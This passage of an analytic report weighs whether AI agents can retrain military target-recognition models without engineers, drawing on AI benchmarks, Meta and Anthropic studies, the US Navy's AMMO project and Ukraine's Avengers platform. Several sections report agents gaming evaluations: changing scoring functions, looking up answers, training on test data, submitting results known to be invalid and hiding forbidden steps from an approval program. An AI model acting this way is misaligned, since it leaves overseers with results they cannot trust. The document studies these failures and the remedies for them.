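A flagged run gets the untrained model's score, so these flags may be why Opus 4.6 scored only 24.7% in programming while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.2%. The link that Rank and colleagues see between ability and rule-breaking is weak. The best agent overall was also the worst offender, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall without any flags.

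### How often agents take a shortcut when there is one

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures the behaviour more systematically. Its multi-step tasks involve processing data, reconstructing files or making programs faster. Each offers natural shortcuts, such as skipping a required check, inferring the answer from nearby files or changing the function that measures success.

Across 13 models, the share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same heavy reinforcement learning, which used an exploit in 0.6% of attempts. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, so it could plausibly teach a model to look for shortcuts, but one pair of models is weak evidence for this. In 72% of the exploits, the model's written reasoning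 openly justified the shortcut, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch many of them, at least in models that still write it out.

These rates come from older models. *BAITBENCH* (August 2026) tested seven newer agents on machine-learning tasks that used tabular data and each contained a planted shortcut. Its judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

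The 13.9% and 57.1% figures come from different tasks with different shortcuts, so they don't show that newer models cheat more. A planted shortcut may also be easier to find than a real one. But the tasks in *BAITBENCH* are closer to retraining, since the agent has to train a model and report how good it is.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found their agent taking shortcuts that nobody had planted. They ran it on 20 research tasks from a benchmark called AIRS-Bench, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. Then they read all of its code by hand and found that only six of the 11 results were clean. In a task that involved answering questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet, extracted the correct answers and built a table to look them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. In another task, it had trained on the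 test examples. In the remaining three, it had started from public models that had probably been trained on the test questions or had already been trained on nearly the same task.

### Whether the tests are to blame

Loosely built tests could explain much of this. The lay summary of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes the shortcuts as moves the task's rules allow. In the same study, simple changes that closed loopholes in the test environment cut exploits by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. On this view, a unit that builds its test properly has little to worry about.

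That explains the mislabelled function-calling data well, but it doesn't explain why agents broke a written rule or submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so they may behave well only when they can solve the task honestly. Retraining a detector for a new kind of camouflage with very few labels could easily be too hard to do honestly, in which case an agent may be more likely to cheat.

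A military unit's internal test may also be no better built than these benchmarks. OpenAI's staff chose MLE-bench's competitions by hand, and at least four of the 75 still leaked their answers. Several of those leaks are listed in the project's public issue tracker, where any user can report a fault. A classified test has far fewer users, and a unit that needs a new model within days has little time to look for faults.

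Field data can leak labels in many ways. If one drone took most of the pictures with vehicles and another took most of the empty ones, the file names may be enough to predict which pictures contain vehicles. Folder names, timestamps and coordinates can also reveal labels. The unit then gets a score that is too high, whether the fault is in the agent or the test.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

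Telling agents to produce valid results has had little effect. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. On MLE-bench, strict written guidelines on validation reduced the selection gap of independent attempts from 5.4 to 3.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Changing what agents can access has worked much better, both in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and in the experiment with hidden evaluation at Meta.

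For the winter job, someone other than the agent should keep a set of labelled pictures on a separate machine. The agent hands over a finished model and gets back only a score. If the agent never learns its score on the pictures that decide the final choice, it can't tune its models to them.

But hidden labels protect a test only if the answers aren't available elsewhere, as the lookup table for the finance questions shows. A military unit has an advantage over public benchmarks here, because nobody has posted last week's drone pictures online with their labels. Before the unit uses the pictures, someone should still remove file names that reveal the answers and check that the same vehicle doesn't appear in both the training and test data.

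A hidden test also leaves less labelled data for training. The arrangement at Meta reserved a fifth of the labelled data, which would be 60 pictures out of 300. Brilliantov and colleagues note that setting up a fixed split took human work for each task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect agents to take over that step, but an agent that prepares its own hidden test may have had access to its labels.

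Premise 3 currently holds only with outside help. An agent can usually choose a fairly good model from those it has trained, especially in one long session with a fixed validation set, but its own report isn't enough to justify deploying that model. People have to supply an independent test and update it when conditions change. For example, a test on autumn pictures can't establish which model works best in snow.

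## Agents doing this work inside companies

Premise 4 is that agents do machine-learning engineering in working organisations without engineers. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies writing about their own systems, and companies are more likely to publish a success than a failure. Their reports are most informative about which steps the agents did, which steps people still did, and how the company measured success.

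### A month of experiments on search suggestions

Li and colleagues had agents improve a search suggestion model on Meta's platform for 31 days. The model ranks the suggested searches people see when they tap the search bar, before they type anything. It predicts whether a person will click on a suggestion and whether they will then engage with what they find. The model is part of a system that handles over a billion requests a day.

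The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each round went as follows:

1. The language model searched Meta's code and the research literature for ideas.
2. It picked seven changes to try.
3. Seven parallel calls to the language model each programmed one change.
4. The seven changed models trained at the same time as a variance probe, a repeat run that shows how much scores move by chance. Each training job used 64 graphics cards.
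5. The harness kept a change if its model beat the probe by a set margin. It recorded the failures so that the agents wouldn't repeat them.

Over 131 rounds, the agents completed 1,097 experiments and accepted 325 changes, using about 360,000 hours of graphics-card time. At the $24 to $85 a day that Brilliantov and colleagues give for one A100 card, that would cost between $360,000 and $1.3 million. A vehicle detector is much cheaper to train, but agents can use this much computing when each experiment is large.

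When progress stalled, engineers suggested specific ideas. They also shortened the warm-up phase of training from 300,000 to 200,000 steps because they wanted models Meta could deploy.

### Slow feedback, misleading scores and shrinking gains

An earlier version of the system ran one experiment at a time, and each took roughly 6 to 10 hours to train and evaluate. In the main campaign, the median experiment took 3.5 hours, and about eight ran in parallel. The campaign completed 1,252 runs in 31 days, including the probes, compared with about 210 if they had run one at a time at that speed.

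Offline scores, which come from stored data, did not reliably predict the effect on users. The earlier version's measure of clicks failed in this way because many clicks came from people going straight to something they already had in mind, which is easy to predict. Engineers looked back at earlier live experiments and found that better predictions of later engagement had tracked live improvements more closely than better click predictions alone. They therefore gave the agents a new objective:

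*L* = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × later-engagement error

Both errors are normalised entropies, meaning the model's log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average rate. A value of 1 means the model is no better than that constant prediction. The original model had a click error of 0.706 and an engagement error of 0.642, which gives *L* = 0.661.

This remedy needs a record of past live experiments. Meta has one because it tests changes on users all the time. A military unit with a new detector would have few past experiments, so its engineers would have to choose the weights mostly by judgment.

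The gains also levelled off after the early successes, partly because agents returned to ideas that had already failed. The earlier version gave the language model the full history of experiments, and 33.8% of its code changes were malformed. The later version gave it a list of failed directions, recent successes not yet in the model being improved, and strict rules for the format of its answers. The share of malformed changes fell to 0.8%.

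The acceptance rate rose from 15.6% to 29.6%, but the objective and the amount of computing had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the better-organised information. Even with that information, the gains levelled off, and the agents found their best model well before the end. Li and colleagues conclude that more computing on the same set of ideas doesn't help. They credit the harness for much of the success, but they used the same language model throughout, so they can't say how much a better one would have added.

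### What the accepted changes were worth

Not all 325 accepted changes are real improvements. Li and colleagues set the acceptance margin at 0.0005, based on the average difference between past repeat runs. If such differences follow a normal distribution with that average size, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time, which is close to the actual acceptance rate.

The final model's results also support this. Its score fell from 0.661 to 0.639, an improvement of 0.0224. The ten largest contributions add up to 0.0227, so the other retained changes produced no net improvement. Li and colleagues regard the acceptances as decisions about where to search next.

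The two largest gains came from ordinary tuning. The agents first reduced a training setting that treats every "no" as having a small chance of being "yes", and later removed it while changing another setting. Several other gains came from designs the team had never tried on this model, such as a gate that learns how much of one layer's output to pass on. The agents found these designs in published research and industry practice. The engineers could have found them there too, but hadn't got round to it.

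All the experiments used the same stored test examples, so the agents could have adapted the model to them. The live test is better evidence. For more than a week, Meta showed some users the new ranking and others the old one. Search volume rose by 0.23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 0.38%. The new model also beat a refreshed version of the old one, so the gain didn't come only from newer data. Measures of later engagement also improved, but Li and colleagues give no figure for them.

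The new model also made the page slower to appear, which engineers accepted after weighing it against the gain. The agents' objective covered only prediction quality, so they had no reason to consider speed. A drone model can likewise become more accurate but too slow to follow a moving vehicle.

The campaign is strong evidence that agents can improve a model in daily use, but weaker evidence that they can keep one up to date, because they mostly changed the model's design. The team also had hundreds of millions of examples, labelled by whether users clicked.

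### Advertising models and YouTube

Two other reports cover similar systems. Gao and colleagues describe the agent for Meta's advertising models that pauses for an engineer's approval between stages. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, 2026) presents agents at YouTube that also deploy their changes.

| System | Steps the agents did | What people kept | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
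| Search suggestions, Meta | Ideas, programming, training, offline evaluation | Objective, search direction, final review, live test | 0.23% more searches in a live test |
| Advertising, Meta | Ideas, planning, programming, training, repairs, analysis, written proposal | Approval at each stage, decision to launch | 2.56% less error offline on one experimental model |
| Recommendations, YouTube | Ideas, programming, training, reward functions, live validation, deployment | Business goals that a change has to serve | Several launches on the live service |

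In one task, the advertising agent had to train an existing model on the latest period of data and report the results, which is almost exactly routine retraining. Gao and colleagues say it completed this and three other multi-step tasks with high reliability. In a comparison of language models on such tasks, the capable ones, including the now old GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, had average completion scores in the high 90s. Agents can therefore do the mechanical part of retraining when the data arrive with their labels and the procedure is known.

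These agents needed a lot of preparation. On basic questions about how Meta trains and runs one model, an agent with a library of instructions specific to Meta's systems was right 68% of the time, compared with 16% for a general machine-learning agent that had tools but no such knowledge. Much of what an engineer knows had therefore gone into the library. An armed force would have to write its own library and update it whenever its software changed.

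The agent sometimes recommended a change after a single good run, when chance could explain the result. It mistook computing faults for failed training and abandoned promising candidates. It also struggled with models that had recently changed a lot, because its ideas suited the older version. That would be a nuisance in retraining, where the model changes with every update. Gao and colleagues claim several times as many finished projects per engineer-week, but give no exact figure or live results.

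At YouTube, one agent quickly tests many ideas on proxy measures, and another checks the promising ones in live use against business results that take longer to appear. The agents also design reward functions, which specify what the recommendation model should aim for. They therefore do some of the work that Meta's engineers keep for themselves, including the live test. This is possible partly because a bad recommendation does little harm and millions of viewers soon provide feedback. *EvoRec* (2026) goes further and proposes four agents that continuously improve a recommendation model and their own methods without human intervention.

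### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

AI companies use agents to build agents, so they are a natural place to check whether engineers are becoming unnecessary. The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent just over eleven weeks inside the company. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

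METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
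| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is lower with other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its figures suggest, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

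METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

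The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well results from tasks with clear answers apply to more complex work. Premise 4 depends on this more complex work, because someone has to decide what a model should do and whether a test measures it.

### Why a faster team may still need its engineers

A team that works twice as fast with AI has not shown that it can work without people. If people must still do a share *h* of the original work at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, the team works 1/*h* times as fast, so it can double its speed while people still do half of the original work.

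| Share of the original work that people still do | Speed of the team |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 times |
| 5% | 20 times |
| 0% | No limit from human work |

A team working at double speed could therefore still have people doing half of the original work. People could even be involved in all of it, if AI helped them do every task in half the time. A team working 20 times as fast would still stop if its last engineer left and nobody else could do the remaining 5%. The calculation leaves out computing and other limits, which would make it even harder to infer from a team's speed what its people do.

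Figures on code have the same limitation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production software. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in the years before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Engineers also direct and review what Claude writes.

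Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert the eightfold figure into research output using standard economic models. If today's code is as good and concise as the older code, the models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. The estimate is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. Even if it is right, it applies only to researchers who use agents, not to agents working without them.

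According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it might soon. Retraining a vehicle detector requires much less than this. METR's finding shows that Anthropic still needs people for its hardest work, but leaves open whether a smaller, more routine job would need them.

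Anthropic's statements on the subject have changed quickly during 2026. In February, its risk report concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

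In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Mowshowitz reports that by late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

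The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has passed it. These disagreements are about speed, and a company could pass the threshold with all its engineers still at work.

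### Agents against 28 safety researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests more directly whether agents need people to guide them. In this study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, agents had to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. The task resembles the winter job in one respect, because the agent has to correct a specific weakness without damaging the model's other abilities.

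The agents, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, first surveyed earlier research. Five of them then worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics card and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents never saw the test examples. They shared their results, so they could build on each other's methods.

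For each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the new model had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If the score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, the model has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The program also rejected any model that had clearly become worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. A team could score a drone model the same way, with separate tests for snow, fog and rain and a check that the model still works on grass.

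For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model on a hidden benchmark. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. So the result depended on a good choice of tests, which people had made.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The agents cost about $4 an hour in language-model fees, excluding the graphics card, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

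This comparison gives the agents an advantage. The researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them, as engineers normally can. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest.

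Another experiment in the study provides more evidence on premise 4. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. Agents in both groups had read the same research, presumably nearly all of it by people, so they still relied on human knowledge. But with good tests, they didn't need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start.

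The agents did need supervision. Automated monitors checked 1,601 runs and found cheating in 2.4% of them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others made training data that imitated the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the program that had to approve their code. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but any cheating the monitors missed is still in the results.

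The researchers also tried the approach on an early version of Opus 4.8, this time with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent. About 2,400 training examples brought the early version close to the released version's scores on the ten faults. The agents can therefore contribute to a commercial model as well as to small test models, though whether a model is safe to release depends on more than these ten faults.

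### Whether people remain out of caution or for their judgment

Companies may still keep engineers on this work out of caution, since a bad change to a search engine or an advertising system can cost a lot of money and managers want a person to be responsible for it. On this view, agents could already do most of the engineers' remaining work. The YouTube system supports this view, because agents there validate and deploy changes that Meta's engineers would test themselves. The 30 human ideas that made no difference also support it.

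The other explanation is that people supply judgment that agents lack. The clearest example is Meta's first objective, which engineers had to recognize as misleading and replace. They also had to notice when the agents were stuck and keep the models deployable. Li and colleagues expect engineers to move from running experiments to directing research, which they think will require more expertise.

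None of these observations shows what would have happened without the engineers. Perhaps the agents would have found a better objective if someone had given them the results of past live tests and asked. Li and colleagues didn't try this, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without human guidance, but the guidance covered only the choice of research direction, and people had chosen the benchmarks beforehand. Both explanations therefore have some support, for different parts of the job. Agents seem able to find ideas and test them without help when feedback is quick and the measure is sound, but there is much less evidence that they can tell when the measure is wrong.

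Human review doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an error either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on loosely defined research tasks, automated work can contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving everyone confident in a wrong result. The paper is about making advanced AI safe, but something similar could happen with a detector. If the test pictures contain no decoys, the scores will mislead both the agent and the engineer who reviews them. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to know something that the test doesn't cover, for example from talking to the drone pilots.

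Premise 4 is false if "without engineers" means that nobody chooses the objective or builds the tools. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that agents can run hundreds of experiments on a model in daily use while engineers step in occasionally. That may be enough for routine retraining, because a team can use the same objective for many updates. A few engineers could then look after many models, but they would have to revisit the objective when it stopped matching what users need, and the Meta case suggests that the agents might not alert them.

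## How armed forces retrain perception models today

Premise 5 is that military retraining is enough like this civilian work for the evidence to carry over. That depends on why military models fail, which steps in fixing them are already automated, and which ones people still do. The US Navy's search for sea mines and Ukraine's search for Russian equipment involve two versions of this retraining.

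### Looking for mines with underwater drones

The Navy sends unmanned underwater vehicles to scan the seabed with sonar and cameras. Automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data, picks out shapes that could be mines. Sailors used to go through the footage themselves, telling explosives from fish traps. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that models on the vehicles now do most of this work, though sailors still review images before they clear a shipping lane. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told Bloomberg that the software had helped halve search times. Missions needed ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter.

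A model that works in one sea can fail in another because objects look different on sand, on rock and among debris. Campbell pointed out that the bottom of the Red Sea doesn't look like the bottom off Hawaii. Opponents also change their mines and tactics. In 2022 the Navy's models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to such changes, according to Verdict.

Part of the delay came from how the Navy installed updates and had little to do with machine learning. The Navy could update the recognition software only when it serviced the vehicle's hardware, according to *Mean time to effect* (2026) by Domino Data Lab, which supplies the Navy's main platform for this work. A finished model could therefore wait months before it reached a vehicle.

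In 2022 DIU and the Navy began Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) to shorten this cycle. They considered 30 proposals and chose five companies: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO*, a page in its product catalogue, lists the parts that the Navy needed. Together they form a loop:

1. Monitoring. Software tracks how the models perform in use. Arize's tool also groups similar recordings, which helps developers spot a new kind of object.
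2. Data return. The vehicle's recordings go back to the developers. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so large files have to wait until the vehicle surfaces.
3. Retraining. Developers train a new model on Domino's platform, which three contractor teams share without exposing their data to each other.
4. Compiling. Software converts the model into a form that runs on the vehicle's own small computer. Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* describes the tool that the Navy chose for this.
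5. Redeployment. The Navy sends the new model to the vehicle remotely when it surfaces. Before, crews had to take the vehicle out of the water.

The Navy tried the full retraining cycle at an exercise in autumn 2023. Its teams collected sensor data, trained new models to recognise a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators.

### From six months to about a week

Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), told Bloomberg that deploying a new model used to take six months and now took less than a week. ExecutiveBiz, citing DIU's June 2024 announcement, reported that update time fell by 97% at the autumn exercise. A 97% cut from six months leaves about five and a half days, which is consistent with Ksiazek's figure.

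Domino Data Lab, the main vendor, has published two different figures for retraining time. A 2024 press release gave two weeks, and a later case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, gives six days without explaining the change.

| Source of the figure | Time to deploy a model | Time to retrain a model |
|---|---|---|
| DIU's project lead, in Bloomberg | 6 months, now under a week | Not given |
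| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | 6 months, now 2 weeks | 12 months, now 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, later case study | 6 months, now 6 days | 12 months, now 6 days |

DIU's figure is the best one to use because DIU was the customer and had less reason to flatter the product, though it wanted to show that its project had worked. Domino's latest figures add up to twelve days if retraining and deployment happen one after the other. A complete update takes about a week only if the two steps overlap or each figure already covers both.

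It is also unclear whether the time is counted from when a drone first records an unfamiliar mine or from when labelled pictures are ready. A week is impressive if it includes working out what the object is and labelling the pictures, but otherwise the hardest part may already be over before the count begins. DIU and Domino also give no detection or false alarm rates for the updated models, so the exercise shows that the Navy can replace a model quickly but not how much better the replacement is.

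The Navy has kept funding the project since the companies' first contracts, which had a ceiling of $7.5 million. A $16.5 million award followed in 2025. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) reports that this award widened the work beyond mines. In April 2026 the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) connects this contract with the Strait of Hormuz, where the Navy was clearing Iranian mines during an uncertain ceasefire.

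Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz in a week instead of a year. This is the company's estimate of its own product, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. The estimate also assumes that someone has pictures of Iranian mines to train on.

### Automating the pipeline, but not the engineer

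AMMO automated a retraining pipeline, which is fixed software that handles data, training jobs, tests and deployment in set steps. Engineers operate the pipeline and write the training programs it runs. An agent that replaced the engineers would have to decide what to do when the set steps don't produce a good model.

| What happens | What the pipeline does | What an engineer or agent has to do |
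|---|---|---|
| New recordings arrive in the usual format | Trains the model again | Nothing |
| A new sonar stores its files differently | Crashes, or trains on scrambled pictures | Find the cause and rewrite the program that reads the files |
| The new model finds a new mine but misses an old one | Blocks the release, if the test includes the old mine | Change the mix of training pictures or the training method |
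| The model raises many alarms on a muddy seabed | Sends an alert | Decide whether to collect labels, retrain or return to an older model |

In AMMO, people do the work in the last column. They include developers at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the marine software company SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. DIU presents the project's purpose as freeing these developers to create and refine the recognition models. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* suggests instead that operators will correct the models themselves, without waiting for AI developers to train new ones. Nothing in DIU's or Domino's descriptions supports this.

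Interviews by Shankar and colleagues showed that many civilian engineers had similar pipelines when AMMO began. AMMO is therefore good evidence that military retraining can follow the civilian pattern, even in a harder setting where vehicles are out of contact for long periods, but it gives no evidence that an agent can do the developers' part.

Neither DIU nor Domino mentions language-model agents in describing the project. This is unsurprising in the 2024 statements, because agents were still poor at machine-learning engineering then. But Domino's August 2026 account still describes teams of contractors working on a shared platform. Some of their developers may well use coding agents even if press releases don't mention it.

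Official plans leave unclear whether agents will take over more of this work. The Pentagon's AI strategy includes a project for quickly designing and deploying agents, but Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the project's purpose as transforming "enterprise workflows", which suggests administrative work more than model development. The Navy's strategy of July 2026 promises machine-learning tools and computing power to "engineers and operators", according to GovCIO's *Navy CTO*. Those tools could include agents. The strategy's main measure is how quickly the Navy turns data into battlefield results, which gives programmes a reason to automate whatever slows them down.

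How much an agent would speed up AMMO depends on which steps take up the week that an update still needs. If an update takes six days and training, debugging and testing take two of them, an agent that did those steps instantly would cut the update to four days. If those steps take five days, it would cut the update to one. DIU hasn't published such a breakdown. An agent may help more by saving labour, because the Navy could keep separate models for the Red Sea, the Baltic and the Pacific without hiring a team for each.

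A working pipeline would also make an agent's job easier by providing tested tools for reading sonar files, starting training jobs and packaging models, much like the library of functions that helped TREX. An agent would also need written instructions about the Navy's systems, as the agent for Meta's advertising models did. AMMO's developers presumably have much of the knowledge needed to write them.

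Some of the work is harder to write down, such as finding out what the software should do. Stanley (2026), in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, described how the team behind Maven, the Pentagon's best-known project for analysing imagery with AI, placed engineers alongside users to study how those users worked and what their data meant. The civilian evidence for agents is weakest on this kind of work.

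### Five million pictures from the front

Ukraine's drones record an enormous amount of video, while a navy looking for a rare mine has little data. The video feeds into DELTA, a system Ukrainian forces use to share information about the battlefield, and a recognition model called Avengers searches it for Russian equipment. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the volume exceeds 100,000 video streams a month and that the system detects 70% of enemy targets in real time.

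The ministry doesn't say how many false alarms come with that 70% detection rate. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that the ministry gave about the same rate in 2025. Retraining may have roughly kept pace with changes in Russian equipment and camouflage, or the ministry may be repeating an old figure.

Avengers Labs is a platform where companies can train their own models on the ministry's data. It contains 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers send in their training and validation code, and the training takes place inside the secure system. Developers can't copy the data.

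In August 2026 the UK government announced that Britain would be the first foreign partner to use the platform. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Because of the delay, outside companies may train models on data showing equipment and tactics that have already changed.

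The first projects under the wider British-Ukrainian agreement provide little evidence about retraining. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at military bases, and another explores low-power chips for drones.

### Who labels the pictures, and how often the model changes

The ministry calls its frames "annotated" but doesn't say who annotated them. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS told Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine was building one "universal military dataset" out of many incompatible systems. Volunteers were gathering much of the wider intelligence by searching Telegram and other apps for reports, photos and videos of Russian vehicles. People who know the equipment therefore did at least some of the work of identifying and locating it, but this doesn't show who drew the boxes in the Avengers pictures.

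The interval between model updates isn't public either. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that new data reach the platform continuously and that its Innovation Center keeps training the Avengers model on new data. UNITED24 Media reports daily additions. But daily additions of images don't imply daily model releases, so there is no public Ukrainian figure to compare with the Navy's week.

Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, offers an even larger collection. In June 2026 it added more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage to its library, all of which has had preliminary labelling and verification, according to RBC-Ukraine. People probably didn't label all of it carefully by hand. At one frame per second, 500,000 hours would yield 1.8 billion frames, 360 times as many as Avengers Labs has. If checking each frame took ten seconds, 2,500 people would need a year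 to check them all.

The preliminary labels therefore probably come mostly from software, describe whole clips, or cover only some of the frames. Labels from software are likely to be wrong or missing when a new vehicle or a new kind of camouflage appears, which is when a unit most needs to retrain.

Russia is also building its own AI for drones. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) identifies training, technology and partnerships as the main drivers of that effort.

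### Working on closed networks

Most of the civilian agents ran on a company's servers and could use the internet. Military data often have to stay on networks that don't allow either. AMMO runs in a part of Amazon's government cloud approved for Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Other recognition models learn from classified images, which have to be kept on a more isolated network.

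An armed force can get a language model onto a classified network by having a company install a commercial model or by running an open-weight model itself. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon has made deals with seven companies to put language models on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic, whose model ran the month of experiments on search suggestions at Meta, is not among them. Its models may reach classified networks by another route, but an armed force should be careful about assuming that another company's model would do as well.

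Tom's Hardware describes these language models as tools for sifting data and finding patterns. Machine-learning engineering also requires direct access to files and programs, which made the largest difference in the study by Brilliantov and colleagues. A security office may hesitate to give an agent that access.

Ukraine's platform raises a similar problem. If developers can only submit code, their agent can't look at the pictures when training goes wrong. It might see an error message and fix a crash, but it would have trouble noticing that the labels in one batch belong to different pictures. The platform's operators could solve this by running the agent inside the secure system. Livingstone reports that British companies will work inside a secure perimeter, but it is unclear whether they may bring an agent.

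Waiting for approval could also leave a closed network with older models. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and a model takes six months to get approval, its time horizon when it arrives will be just under a third of the newest public model's. This matters less for routine updates that an older model can do reliably.

How much worse open-weight models perform than commercial ones seems to depend on the task. They do about as well as the leading commercial models on the easier Kaggle competitions, but they can do much worse on less structured work. TREX's experiments improved the result less than half as often when the open-weight Qwen3-Next-80B planned them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and GLM 5.3 fell well short of Opus 5.5 on SINGULARITY-BENCH. Many of the strongest open-weight models in these tests are Chinese, and a Western armed force may refuse to run them even on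 its own machines.

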